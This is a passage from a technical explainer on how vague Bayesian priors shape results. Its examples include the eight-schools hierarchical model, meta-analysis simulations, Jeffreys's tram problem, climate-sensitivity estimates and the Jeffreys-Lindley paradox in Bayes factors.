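| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.5% |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 0.6 | 3% | 8.5 | 1.6% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 4.8 | 17% | 10.9 | 7% |

Under an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior, the median spread between schools was 1.20 points without the data and 1.17 with them. The prior puts 94% of its probability between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood is nearly flat, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior. The estimated probability that a ninth school would gain more than 20 points is 1 in 200 under this prior and 1 in 13 under the uniform one.

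The estimate for the school with the largest gain changes less, from 8.0 to 11.4 points, which is small relative to the standard error of 15. An analyst who checked only the average effect or the individual schools might reasonably conclude that the prior hardly mattered. The forecast for the ninth school is the most sensitive to the prior because it depends on the upper tail of ω.

Gelman points out that the inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior would look the flattest of the three he fitted if plotted on a logarithmic axis. A prior's apparent flatness in a plot is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A log-flat prior violates Savage's conditions for stable estimation because its density for ω rises without limit as ω approaches zero, where the likelihood is still high.

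### Three schools and the half-Cauchy repair

Gelman then kept only the first three schools, with gains of 28, 8 and −3 points. Three groups are just enough for a proper posterior under the uniform prior, but the result has an extremely long tail. The repair was a half-Cauchy prior, which is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution centred on zero:

density of ω ∝ 1 ÷ (1 + (ω/A)²)

The scale A of the half-Cauchy prior is also its median. Gelman set A to 25, a little higher than he expected the spread between groups to be. The prior density is nearly flat well below 25 points and falls like 1/ω² far above it, so the posterior tail falls like 1/ω⁴ instead of the 1/ω² that a flat prior gives.

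| Prior | Median spread (points) | 97.5th percentile of the spread | Chance that the effect in a fourth school is more than 100 points from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on ω | 23 | 570 | 13% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 11 | 57 | 1% |
| Exponential, 1% chance above 100 | 9 | 45 | 0.5% |

A spread of 570 points is impossible on a test whose scores span 600 points. Gelman puts a realistic upper limit at about 100. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean of ω is infinite, because the posterior density falls off like 1/ω² for large ω, and the area under ω × 1/ω² is infinite. The mean of simulated draws would therefore never settle as the number of draws grows.

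The exponential prior in the last row is a penalised-complexity prior, a type that Daniel Simpson and colleagues described in a 2017 paper. It takes a model with no variation between groups as the simple base case and makes larger departures from it steadily less probable. When group effects are normally distributed, this gives an exponential prior on ω, as Röver and colleagues note. A single judgement by the analyst, such as a 1% chance that the spread exceeds 100 points, fixes the whole curve.

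Weakly informative priors, such as the half-Cauchy and exponential, exclude absurd values but include less information than the analyst has. The three-school result is still sensitive to these priors, because three schools are too few to determine how much schools differ. With a half-Cauchy scale of 2.5 the median spread is about 2 points, with 25 it is 11, and with 250 it is about 20. However, the remaining judgement is now a statement about test scores that a teacher could dispute, unlike the number 0.001.

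When a model has many spreads, Gelman estimates the prior's scale A from the data. In an experiment with nine sources of variation, some with very few groups, separate uniform priors allowed extremely large spreads. A shared half-Cauchy prior, with A estimated at 1.8 (95% interval 0.5 to 5.1), left most of the medians about where they were and lowered the upper ends of their intervals. This works because nine imprecisely estimated spreads together contain some information about how large spreads in that experiment tend to be.

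### Thirteen vague priors in a simulation

The eight schools are a single dataset, which might be unusual. Meta-analysis offers a broader test of the same two-level model, in which the spread is now the variation in true effect between studies. Lambert, Sutton and colleagues (2005), in *How vague is vague? A simulation study*, simulated meta-analyses with 5, 10 or 30 studies and three different spreads, generating 1,000 datasets for each of the nine combinations. They analysed the data in WinBUGS, a version of BUGS, under 13 priors that an analyst might reasonably call vague. Each prior was set on the variance, the standard deviation or the precision.

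When there are few data, the choice of vague prior can change the results, and priors on spreads are a bigger problem than priors on averages.

Vague priors can distort the estimated spread between groups at either the low or the high end. A gamma(0.1, 0.1) prior on the precision puts a soft lower limit of about 0.32 on the spread, so it pushes the estimate upwards if the true spread is only 0.1. A uniform prior on the variance instead gives too much weight to large spreads. With five studies, the posterior density of the spread ω falls only as 1/ω³, so the expected variance keeps growing slowly as the prior's upper limit rises. Raising that limit from 1,000 to 10,000 to be safe would therefore increase the posterior standard deviation of the average effect.

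Lambert and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of estimates of the average effect and the variance depended strongly on the prior for the variance. In *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues (2019) studied the forecast for a new study. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 meta-analyses with between 4 and 20 studies. They then computed a 95% prediction interval for the next study's true effect under each of 11 vague priors and counted how often the interval contained that effect.

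No prior was accurate in every case with fewer than ten studies. With seven studies, gamma(0.001, 0.001) gave intervals that were too narrow whenever the studies differed appreciably, while gamma(0.01, 0.01) gave intervals containing the true effect at least 95% of the time. With 15 studies, gamma(0.01, 0.01) also gave intervals that were too narrow when the between-study variance was 0.1 or more. Five of the other priors, including the uniform prior on the spread, were accurate in those cases. In eight published meta-analyses from leading medical journals, the intervals also depended on the prior.

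Röver and colleagues explain that a credible interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, so it will cover too often for some true spreads and too rarely for others. A Bayesian can therefore object to testing coverage at individual values of the true spread. That objection works for a prior that describes somebody's expectations. It is much weaker for gamma(0.001, 0.001), because nobody believes that true spreads follow that distribution. Correct coverage on average over that prior guarantees nothing of interest, and for an improper uniform prior no such average exists.

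### Senn's objection

The statistician Stephen Senn argues in *Trying to be precise about vagueness* (2007) that all 13 of the simulation's priors are unreasonable because each makes the prior on the spread of treatment effects independent of the prior on the average effect. He explains in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* (2012) that treatment effects are much more likely to vary a lot when they are large.

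Suppose a drug's true log odds ratio averages exactly zero across trials, with a standard deviation of 1. The drug would multiply the odds of recovery by more than 2.7 in about one trial in six and divide them by more than 2.7 in another one in six, and the benefit and harm would have to cancel out almost perfectly. A drug that does nothing in any trial is a far more natural explanation of a zero average. Yet under independent priors on the average and the spread, learning that the average is zero does not make a large spread any less probable.

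Röver and colleagues accept that one can argue for a dependent prior, though they recommend independent ones. They add that analysts often build in some dependence without noticing, because a constant spread on the logarithmic scale becomes a spread proportional to the effect on the original scale. That is true of odds ratios, but it answers only part of Senn's objection. The spread is proportional to the odds ratio itself, which is 1 rather than 0 for a drug with no effect, so the drug in the example keeps its implausible variation.

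Senn's objection applies to all 13 forms of the prior on the spread and to every value in the thousandfold range of ε, so comparing them cannot reveal the problem. An analyst should therefore include at least one prior in which the spread depends on the effect, for example by making the scale of the half-normal or half-Cauchy a fraction of the average effect's size. Senn recommends reporting a fixed-effect analysis, which weights the trials only by their own precision, together with frequentist results and diagnostic plots. This is sensible for a small meta-analysis because the fixed-effect result doesn't involve the prior on the spread. But if the trials really differ, a fixed-effect analysis doesn't provide a forecast for a new trial.

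Senn also proposes testing whether a supposedly genuine prior can still produce a meta-analysis when there is only one trial. A uniform prior on the spread fails because it needs three trials. A half-Cauchy or exponential prior passes, provided the prior on the average effect also works with one trial, but the forecast for a second trial then depends entirely on the prior for the spread. Lambert and co-authors responded to the 2007 paper in *Comments on ‘Trying to be precise about vagueness’ by Stephen Senn* (2007).

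### Half-t or inverse-gamma?

The half-Cauchy is the widest member of the half-t family, which consists of Student's t distributions centred on zero and restricted to positive values. A half-t prior has a scale and a number of degrees of freedom. One degree of freedom gives the half-Cauchy, and as the number increases, the tail gets lighter and the distribution approaches the half-normal.

*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (Brehm, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) compared the half-t and inverse-gamma families under 14 settings. One of its three models used the standard errors from the eight schools, with 100 simulated datasets for each true spread. The table shows some of the results for a true spread of 10 points. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the 95% interval contained the true spread.

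| Prior | Average estimate of the spread | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 2.4 | 20% |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 5.2 | 88% |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 12 | 8.6 | 100% |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 10 | 8.0 | 100% |
| Inverse-gamma(2, 200), equivalent to a scale of 10 | 10.8 | 100% |

A half-t prior with a scale of 1 gave the worst result in the table. That scale comes from published advice for default use and suits effects around 1 in size, but test scores vary by tens of points. An inverse-gamma prior with a well-chosen scale did better than the half-t with the same scale. So the choice of family matters less than the choice of scale, and switching from an inverse-gamma to a half-t does not protect an analyst who copies the scale from a different problem.

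These results make the last three priors look better than they would in practice, because Brehm and colleagues set the priors' scales from the true spread, which a real analyst does not know. When they set the scale too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the estimates shifted in the same direction. With the scale too high, the estimates averaged 14.3 under the inverse-gamma prior and 9.1 under the half-t, so the half-t was less affected by that error. With the scale too low, the averages were 8.1 and 6.6.

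When the true spread was 0.4 points, the average estimate under a half-t prior with four degrees of freedom and scale 0.4 was 0.400, which is also the mean of that prior. The eight experiments are far too noisy to detect such a small spread, so the estimate looks accurate only because the prior mean equals the true value. Across all three models, Brehm and colleagues found less bias with half-t priors in most settings, but also longer intervals and more trouble with the simulation when the true spread was very small.

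Later work has moved away from the half-Cauchy towards priors with lighter tails. A half-Cauchy with scale 25 gives a 16% prior chance of a spread above 100 points and a 5% chance of one above 300. Data from eight schools remove most of this probability, but with three schools a noticeable part of it can remain. Heavy tails can also make simulation slow or unstable. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses half-normal priors for this reason, and can do so because its design has at least 100 sites, so the data determine the spread well.

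Half-normal, half-Cauchy and exponential priors also make sensitivity checks easier. Increasing the scale raises the probability that the spread exceeds any given value, and Röver and colleagues note that the posterior then shifts in the same direction. Two fits, one with a small scale and one with a large scale, therefore bracket the estimates of the spread for every scale in between. The gamma(ε, ε) family lacks this property. In the eight-school data, raising ε from 0.001 to 1 doubles the median spread from 0.6 to 1.2 points but cuts the chance of a spread above 10 from 3% to 0.2%. An analyst would therefore conclude that the larger ε implies more variation between schools when looking at the median, but less when looking at the ninth school.

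A sensitivity check has to cover a realistic range of priors. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) sensibly advises against extremely vague priors when there are few groups, and suggests matching the peak of an inverse-gamma prior to a plausible variance. Its sensitivity check changed the shape parameter by 25% in each direction and found no substantive difference. But the check kept the peak fixed, so it did not vary the guess at a plausible variance, on which the method depends.

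One way to find a realistic range is to ask about differences between groups, which people can picture more easily than a standard deviation. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes asking researchers for the largest discrepancy there could be between two comparable studies. Under the hierarchical model, the true effects in two groups differ by less than 2.8ω in 95% of pairs. If teachers agree that coaching could hardly ever help one school by 50 points more than another, the spread ω is probably no more than about 18 points. If some teachers say 25 and others 100, the limits are 9 and 36 points, and the analyst can refit the model with a prior scale that matches each limit.

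## When does the upper limit of a uniform prior decide the forecast?

When data cannot rule out very large values of an unknown quantity, only the upper limit of a uniform prior excludes them. This is why a uniform prior on the spread between groups needs at least three groups. The same problem arises whenever the likelihood falls slowly or levels off above zero as the unknown quantity grows. Jeffreys's tram problem is an example that can be solved by hand, and in estimates of future global warming, a lot can depend on the limit.

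### One tram

A town numbers its trams from 1 to N. A visitor who doesn't know N sees tram number 100. How many trams does the town have?

If there are N trams and the visitor is equally likely to see any of them, the probability of seeing number 100 is 1/N when N is at least 100, and zero otherwise. The likelihood is highest at N = 100, but that is a poor estimate because it would mean the visitor happened to see the highest-numbered tram. The likelihood falls slowly as N increases, so it is only a hundred times lower at N = 10,000 than at N = 100, and there are far more large values of N than small ones.

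Suppose the prior is uniform from 1 to a limit M. The posterior is then proportional to 1/N between y = 100 and M. Treating N as continuous, the area under this curve is ln(M/y), and the area under N × 1/N is M − y. The median is the value that splits ln(M/y) in half. Therefore

posterior mean ≈ (M − y) ÷ ln(M/y)

posterior median ≈ √(yM)

The BUGS Book simulates the problem with M = 5,000 and gets a mean of 1,274 and a median of 722. With M = 15,000, the mean is 3,041 and the median is 1,258. The formulas give slightly lower figures, partly because the simulations have Monte Carlo error (about 11 for the first mean).

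The visitor might also want to forecast the next tram's number. If there are N trams, the chance that it is above 100 is 1 − 100/N. Averaged over the posterior, this chance is 1 − (1 − y/M) ÷ ln(M/y).

| Upper limit M | Posterior mean | Posterior median | Chance that the next tram's number is above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 391 | 316 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 1,253 | 707 | 75% |
| 15,000 | 2,974 | 1,225 | 80% |
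| 500,000 | 58,700 | 7,071 | 88% |

The estimate keeps growing with the upper limit M, however large M already is. Tripling M multiplies the median by about 1.7, and the mean grows almost in proportion to M. As M goes to infinity, so does the area ln(M/y), so the posterior is improper if there is no limit.

The last column is also hard to believe. Before the visitor has seen any trams, the second tram's number is as likely to be lower than the first as higher. Under a uniform prior up to 500,000, a number as low as 100 is extremely unlikely, so the forecast is that the next number will almost certainly be higher.

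### A prior that falls as N grows

Jeffreys suggested a prior proportional to 1/N, which treats each doubling of N as about equally probable. The posterior is then proportional to 1/N², and

posterior median ≈ 2yM ÷ (M + y)

posterior mean ≈ yM ln(M/y) ÷ (M − y)

As the upper limit M grows, the median approaches 2y, or 200 trams. In the BUGS Book's simulations, the median is 197 with a limit of 5,000 and 200 with a limit of 15,000. The chance that the next tram's number is above 100 is ½(1 − y/M), which is 49% with a limit of 5,000 and close to 50% with a limit of 15,000.

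But the mean rises from 409 to 520 between the same two limits, and it keeps rising without converging, by about 230 trams for every tenfold increase in M. An analyst would therefore call the result robust or sensitive depending on whether they reported the median or the mean. The 95th percentile converges slowly to 2,000. It is about 1,450 with a limit of 5,000 and 1,780 with a limit of 15,000.

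More sightings make the forecast much less sensitive to the upper limit. If the visitor sees three trams and the highest number is 100, the likelihood is proportional to 1/N³. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is about 196 if the limit is 5,000 and 199 if it is 15,000.

### Why high climate sensitivities are hard to rule out

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change [IPCC], 2007). The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report describes the observational evidence on the upper end of its range as weak.

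The main reason is that observations constrain the reciprocal of the sensitivity more directly than the sensitivity itself. The Earth loses more heat to space as it warms, and the feedback parameter λ is the extra loss per degree of warming, in watts per square metre. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, warming continues until the extra heat loss equals that amount, so the sensitivity is S = 3.7/λ.

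The IPCC reports an estimate by Forster and Gregory, from satellite and temperature data for 1985 to 1996, of λ = 2.3 ± 1.4. If the 1.4 is two standard errors, one standard error is 0.7. Sensitivities of 1 and 2 °C correspond to λ = 3.7 and 1.85, which are 2.6 standard errors apart, so they are easy to tell apart with these data. Sensitivities of 10 and 20 °C correspond to λ = 0.37 and 0.185, only about a quarter of a standard error apart. Even at λ = 0, which means unlimited warming, the likelihood is still about 0.5% of its peak.

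A uniform prior on S with no upper limit would therefore give an improper posterior, as it does for the trams. The next table shows this simplified estimate under four priors. A uniform prior on λ is equivalent to a prior on S proportional to 1/S², which gives little weight to high sensitivities.

| Prior | Median sensitivity (°C) | 97.5th percentile (°C) | Chance that the sensitivity exceeds 6 °C |
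|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on λ | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| Uniform on S, up to 10 °C | 2.2 | 8.2 | 7% |
| Uniform on S, up to 18.5 °C | 2.3 | 14.5 | 13% |
| Uniform on S, up to 50 °C | 2.5 | 42 | 23% |

The published ranges differ in the same way. Forster and Gregory's data gave 1.0 to 4.1 °C with a prior close to uniform on λ, and the IPCC's table lists 1.2 to 14.2 °C for the same data with a uniform prior on S up to 18.5 °C.

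The studies the IPCC compared used different upper limits, so the IPCC set the probability above 10 °C to zero in every curve and rescaled the rest. It acknowledged that this changes medians and upper percentiles. In the table, lowering the limit from 18.5 to 10 °C roughly halves the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C, with no change in the data.

Raising the upper limit from 10 to 18.5 °C hardly changes the median, but many uses of the forecast depend on the tail. If the damage from warming grew with the square of the temperature rise, the higher limit would double the expected damage.

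### The case for a uniform prior on sensitivity

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, examined how much such results depend on the prior. They used a simple model of the Earth's heat balance, the twentieth-century warming that other studies had attributed to greenhouse gases, and the rate at which the oceans absorb heat. According to the IPCC, the 5–95% range for climate sensitivity was 1.2 to 11.8 °C with a uniform prior on the sensitivity and 1.2 to 5.2 °C with a uniform prior on the transient climate response. The transient response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years.

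The lower end of the range is the same under both priors, but the upper end more than doubles. Frame and his co-authors proposed that analysts use a uniform prior on the quantity they want to forecast, so a study of eventual warming would use a uniform prior on climate sensitivity. The IPCC used that prior for most of the studies in its 2007 comparison.

In 2014, Frame and colleagues corrected an error pointed out by Nic Lewis, who has published several estimates of climate sensitivity. They had used a histogram of simulated values where they needed a likelihood. Fixing this and a mistake in the dates of the ocean data raised the upper end of the range under the uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C. They maintained that their central point, the importance of prior assumptions, still stood. The results support this, since switching between the two priors changed the upper end by more than twice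 as much as the correction did.

### Two objections to the uniform prior

In a 2006 blog post, *comment on frame et al*, the climate scientist James Annan welcomed the demonstration that priors matter but rejected the rule of placing a uniform prior on whichever quantity is being forecast. In a numerical counterexample from Annan and a colleague, Julia Hargreaves, an instrument measures a positive quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. Under a uniform prior on X, the chance that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. If the analyst wants to forecast X⁴ instead, the rule requires a uniform prior on X⁴, equivalent to a prior on X proportional to X³. The chance that X⁴ exceeds 81 is then 7.8%. But X⁴ exceeds 81 exactly when X exceeds 3, so the rule gives two different probabilities for the same event.

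This is another form of the coin problem from the first section, and it refutes the claim that the rule is objective. It doesn't show that any particular uniform prior is unreasonable, which Annan judges by looking at what the prior implies. A uniform prior makes a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C ten times as probable as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C. In a later post, *Yet more on uniform priors and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2013), Annan calculates that a uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C puts 70% of its probability above 6 °C. Annan's proposed Cauchy prior puts 18% there, which Annan still considers rather high.

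The data do not set an upper bound on the sensitivity. As a reader commented under that post, an analyst who wants a 10% chance of a sensitivity above 30 °C can therefore always find an upper limit for the prior that produces it. In the simplified example above, a limit of about 65 °C is enough.

In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) discusses a paper by Annan and Hargreaves, who found that estimates of climate sensitivity under a uniform prior depended strongly on the prior's upper limit. With priors they considered reasonable, there was a 95% probability that the sensitivity was below about 4 °C. Curry was not convinced. She argued that the level of ignorance is too great for any single probability distribution, and suggested methods that assign ranges of probability instead. Reporting the forecast under several defensible priors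 is a simple step in that direction, and Annan recommends it too.

In *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis (2014) objected to the uniform prior and reanalysed the data of Frame and his co-authors with a Jeffreys prior. The median estimate of climate sensitivity was 2.4 °C. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the median was almost 50% higher and the 95th percentile nearly three times as high.

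The Jeffreys prior falls steeply as the sensitivity rises, because each extra degree changes the observable quantities less than the one before. At 5 °C it is less than a hundredth of its peak value. Lewis admits that most climate scientists would find it ridiculous as an opinion about the climate, but regards it as a weighting that lets the data determine the result. In support, Lewis shows that the profile likelihood method, which uses no prior, gives very similar ranges.

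That agreement is good evidence that the long upper tail came from the uniform prior rather than the data, but weaker evidence that the Jeffreys result is the best forecast. As Lewis notes, statisticians often design such priors to reproduce the ranges of non-Bayesian methods, so some agreement is expected.

Lewis and Annan both reject the uniform prior, but they disagree about what a prior is. In the comments on the 2013 post, Lewis argues that a non-informative prior has no direct interpretation as a probability, and Annan replies that a prior is a probability distribution by definition. The difference matters because Lewis's method estimates what one set of observations implies on its own, while Annan holds that forecast users want an estimate based on everything known, including evidence from outside the study.

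Annan's question is the relevant one for a forecast that will guide decisions, because people who act on a 5% chance of extreme warming treat it as a real probability. The prior behind it therefore has to be defensible. A commenter in the blog discussion *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015) asks whether anyone thought, before running the model, that a sensitivity of 10 to 20 °C was plausible. If not, that range should have a lower prior probability than 0 to 10 °C.

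### What later assessments do

According to Lewis, the IPCC's next report, in 2013, showed Forster and Gregory's result with a median of 1.5 or 1.6 °C on the original basis and 2.4 °C under the uniform prior.

Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined studies of individual feedbacks, such as those from clouds and water vapour, with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from past cold and warm periods. Their base prior was uniform on each of six feedbacks. As a check, they replaced it with a prior uniform on climate sensitivity from near 0 to 20 °C, and they repeated the comparison without the studies of individual feedbacks.

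| Evidence | Prior | 66% range (°C) | 95th percentile (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Uniform on feedbacks | 2.6–3.9 | 4.7 |
| All | Uniform on sensitivity | 2.8–4.5 | 5.7 |
| Without feedback studies | Uniform on feedbacks | 2.4–4.1 | 5.2 |
| Without feedback studies | Uniform on sensitivity | 2.8–5.2 | 6.9 |

Sherwood and colleagues call the full result encouragingly stable. That is fair for the 66% range, whose ends move by 0.2 and 0.6 °C. The 95th percentile moves by 1 °C, which may matter to someone planning for bad outcomes, but this is far smaller than the gap between 5.2 and 11.8 °C in the 2005 study. Much of the improvement comes from evidence on past cold periods, which gave the strongest constraint on high sensitivities. Sherwood and colleagues conclude that the upper tail depends strongly on the prior when the feedback studies are left out.

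They also found that the uniform prior on sensitivity implies an odd assumption about the feedbacks. A high sensitivity requires the six feedbacks to add up to almost zero. To make high values common, the prior must assume that the feedbacks tend to cancel out, with a correlation of −0.83 between any one of them and the sum of the other five. Nobody has a physical reason to assume this in advance. The check compared two kinds of prior but kept the uniform prior's upper limit at 20 °C, so it did not show how much that limit matters.

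The IPCC's 2021 report combined several lines of evidence without a formal Bayesian calculation and gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C for equilibrium climate sensitivity.

### How to tell whether a limit matters

The BUGS Book advises analysts to check that the posterior lies well away from the prior's limits. Sometimes a histogram of the posterior draws makes it obvious that it doesn't. For example, after 50 years without a flood, a uniform prior from 0 to 0.01 on the yearly flood rate gives a posterior density that is still at 61% of its peak at the upper limit, so the histogram stops abruptly there.

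Looking at the histogram is not enough to tell whether the upper limit matters. With one tram and a limit of 5,000, the limit determines the answer even though the posterior there is only 2% of its peak. The range between 1,000 and 5,000 is so wide that it holds a lot of probability even where the curve is low.

A better test is to multiply the posterior density at the upper limit, M, by M. Under a uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood. If the likelihood does not rise beyond M, the density between M and 2M would be no higher than at M, so doubling the limit could add at most this product, as a share of the existing posterior. An analyst can estimate the product by multiplying the share of existing draws in the top tenth of the range by ten.

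| Example | Limit | Height at the limit, as a share of the peak | Most that doubling the limit could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, none in 50 years | 0.01 a year | 61% | 77% |
| One tram | 5,000 | 2% | 26% |
| Climate sensitivity, simplified example | 18.5 °C | 1% | 10% |
| Floods, none in 50 years | 0.1 a year | 0.7% | 3% |

In the last row, the limit barely affects the forecast. Removing it would raise the chance of a flood in the next ten years only from 16.3% to 16.7%.

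Even a small amount of probability added by raising the limit can change the forecast's mean or an upper percentile, because all of it lies at the extreme end. The analyst should therefore also compare the forecast's median, mean and an upper percentile under limits several times higher. One fit with the highest limit is enough, because discarding the draws above any lower limit gives the results for that limit.

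As with the spread between groups, how fast the posterior falls determines which summaries converge as the upper limit increases. If it falls like 1/N, as it does with one observed tram and a uniform prior, none of them converge. The mean converges only if the posterior falls faster than 1/N².

An infinite posterior mean is not always a practical problem. With a uniform prior on λ, the posterior density for the climate sensitivity S falls like 1/S², so its mean is infinite in principle. But the tail holds so little probability that each tenfold increase in an upper limit on S would add only about 0.02 °C to the mean.

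A limit has no practical effect on the forecast when the likelihood falls almost to zero well before the limit. For the GREAT trial of a heart-attack drug, the BUGS Book uses a uniform prior from −10 to 10 on the log odds ratio. The estimate is −0.75 with a standard error of 0.37, so the nearer limit is 25 standard errors away. Such a limit can still affect a comparison between two models.

A limit can also legitimately change the answer if it is a fact about the world. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a thermometer with a standard error of 2 °C that reads 1.5 °C in liquid fresh water, which must be between 0 and 100 °C. With a uniform prior over that range, the posterior mean is 2.27 °C. The lower limit correctly raises the estimate by almost 0.8 °C, and the upper limit has no effect.

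The limits on climate sensitivity had a weaker basis. The IPCC explained that the limits generally covered the range experts considered possible, but also that analysts needed a limit because computing time restricted how many simulations they could run.

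## Why can a stable estimate hide an unstable model comparison?

In the GREAT trial, widening the uniform prior on the log odds ratio from ±10 to ±100 would not change the estimate. But if the analyst compared this model with one in which the drug has no effect, the wider prior would multiply the odds in favour of the no-effect model by ten. Many forecasts average several models and give more weight to those that predicted the data better. Those weights can depend heavily on a prior that has no visible influence on any estimate.

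### From marginal likelihood to model weight

The marginal likelihood is the probability (or, for continuous data, the density) that a model and its prior together assign to the observed data. It is the divisor in Bayes' rule and equals the likelihood averaged over the prior. Within one model, it only rescales the posterior, so analysts usually ignore it. When they compare models, the data affect the result only through each model's marginal likelihood.

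For the treatment that worked for seven of ten patients, the marginal likelihood under a uniform prior is 1/11, or 9%. This is well below the likelihood's peak of 27%, because the prior also covers rates such as 0.2, where seven successes would be very unlikely. A model that fixes the rate at 0.5 gives the data a probability of 12%. The Bayes factor for an unknown rate against a rate of one half is the ratio of the two, 0.78. Two rules turn it into a forecast:

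posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

averaged forecast = sum over models of (posterior probability of the model × its forecast)

If the two models start with equal odds, the unknown-rate model ends with a probability of 44%, and the forecast for the eleventh patient is 57% instead of 67%.

### One estimate, three Bayes factors

Suppose an experiment estimates an effect at 2.5 units, with a standard error of 1. One model fixes the effect at zero, and the other uses a uniform prior for it from −A to A.

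Under the first model, the density of an estimate of 2.5 is exp(−2.5²/2)/√(2π), or 0.0175. Under the second, it is the normal likelihood averaged over the prior. The prior density is 1/(2A), and the area under the likelihood is 1 as long as the prior's limits lie well beyond the estimate, so the marginal likelihood is 1/(2A). If A rises tenfold, the marginal likelihood falls tenfold. The posterior doesn't change, because 1/(2A) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels.

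| Limit A | Posterior mean, if there is an effect | Bayes factor for an effect | Probability of an effect, from equal prior odds | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.85 | 74% | 1.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.285 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.029 | 3% | 0.07 |

The 95% interval for the effect within the second model runs from about 0.5 to 4.5 in every row. An analyst who compared only these intervals would call the result robust, even though the averaged forecast falls by a factor of 27. In the tram problem, raising the limit changed the estimate itself, so an ordinary check would reveal the sensitivity to the prior.

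The effect appears whenever the prior under one model is more concentrated around zero than the prior under the other. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that neither model has to fix the parameter at exactly zero. If the "no effect" model instead gives the parameter a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, the last Bayes factor in the table changes only from 0.0285 to 0.0278.

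### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Jeffreys worked on this problem from the 1930s. In a 1934 letter to Fisher, he complained that scientists kept an extra term in a formula if it exceeded "some arbitrary multiple of its standard error", and wanted a rule with an argument behind it. The 1939 edition of *Theory of Probability* gives one. For a parameter with a uniform prior over a range of length m, an estimate a, and a standard error s much smaller than m,

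Bayes factor for no effect ≈ m/(s√(2π)) × exp(−a²/2s²)

With a = 2.5, s = 1 and m = 20, this is 0.35, the reciprocal of the 2.85 in the table. Jeffreys recognized in 1935 that if nothing is known about the range, m is effectively infinite and no number of observations could establish a difference.

Dennis Lindley's 1957 article *A statistical paradox* made the conflict with ordinary significance tests famous. Lindley held the estimate at a fixed number of standard errors from zero and let the sample grow. The standard error s shrinks, so the Bayes factor in favor of no effect rises without limit. A result can therefore be significant at the 5% level while the posterior probability of no effect is 95%. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, calculates that this takes 16,818 measurements for an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, given equal prior odds and a normal prior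 with the same standard deviation as the error of one measurement.

M. S. Bartlett pointed out the same year that Lindley had left the length of the prior's interval out of the formula. He added that a uniform prior over the whole number line would give infinite support to the hypothesis of no effect, a "silly answer". According to an editorial note, Lindley agreed and apologised. Wagenmakers and Ly argue that Jeffreys had already made both points two decades earlier. Many authors now call the sample-size version the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and the prior-width version Bartlett's paradox.

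The two versions are mathematically equivalent, as Robert notes, because only the ratio of the prior's width to the standard error matters. They differ in practice because the estimate of a real effect does not stay 2.5 standard errors from zero as data accumulate. If four times as much data gave the same estimate of 2.5, the standard error would be 0.5 and the estimate would be five standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor for an effect would then be 168, even with A = 1,000. Widening the prior lowers this Bayes factor in proportion, while moving the estimate further from zero raises it exponentially. Vague priors therefore distort comparisons most when the evidence is moderate.

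### How far real comparisons move

Only some of the priors in a model have this effect. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022), in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, generated four observations from a straight line and compared a model with a slope against one without. Both models had an intercept with the same prior. Widening that prior lowered both marginal likelihoods, and the Bayes factor settled at a constant value that favoured the slope. Widening the prior on the slope lowered only the marginal likelihood of the model with a slope, and once that prior's standard deviation passed 500, the Bayes factor favoured the wrong model.

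Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025) tested for a slope in simulated data in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*. When they widened the priors from a standard deviation of 2 to 1,000, the posteriors stayed largely identical, but the Bayes factor for a slope fell from 2,465 to 9.89. The probability of no slope rose from 0.04% to over 9%.

For a normal model with known variance, *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that any significant two-sided result has a critical prior variance at which the preferred model switches. For a normal prior centred on zero, the critical standard deviation is 6.4 standard errors when the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero, 22.6 when it is 2.5, and about 268,000 when it is 5. In the first two cases, an analyst who picks a prior standard deviation of 100 standard errors to be safe will therefore favour the null model because of that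 choice.

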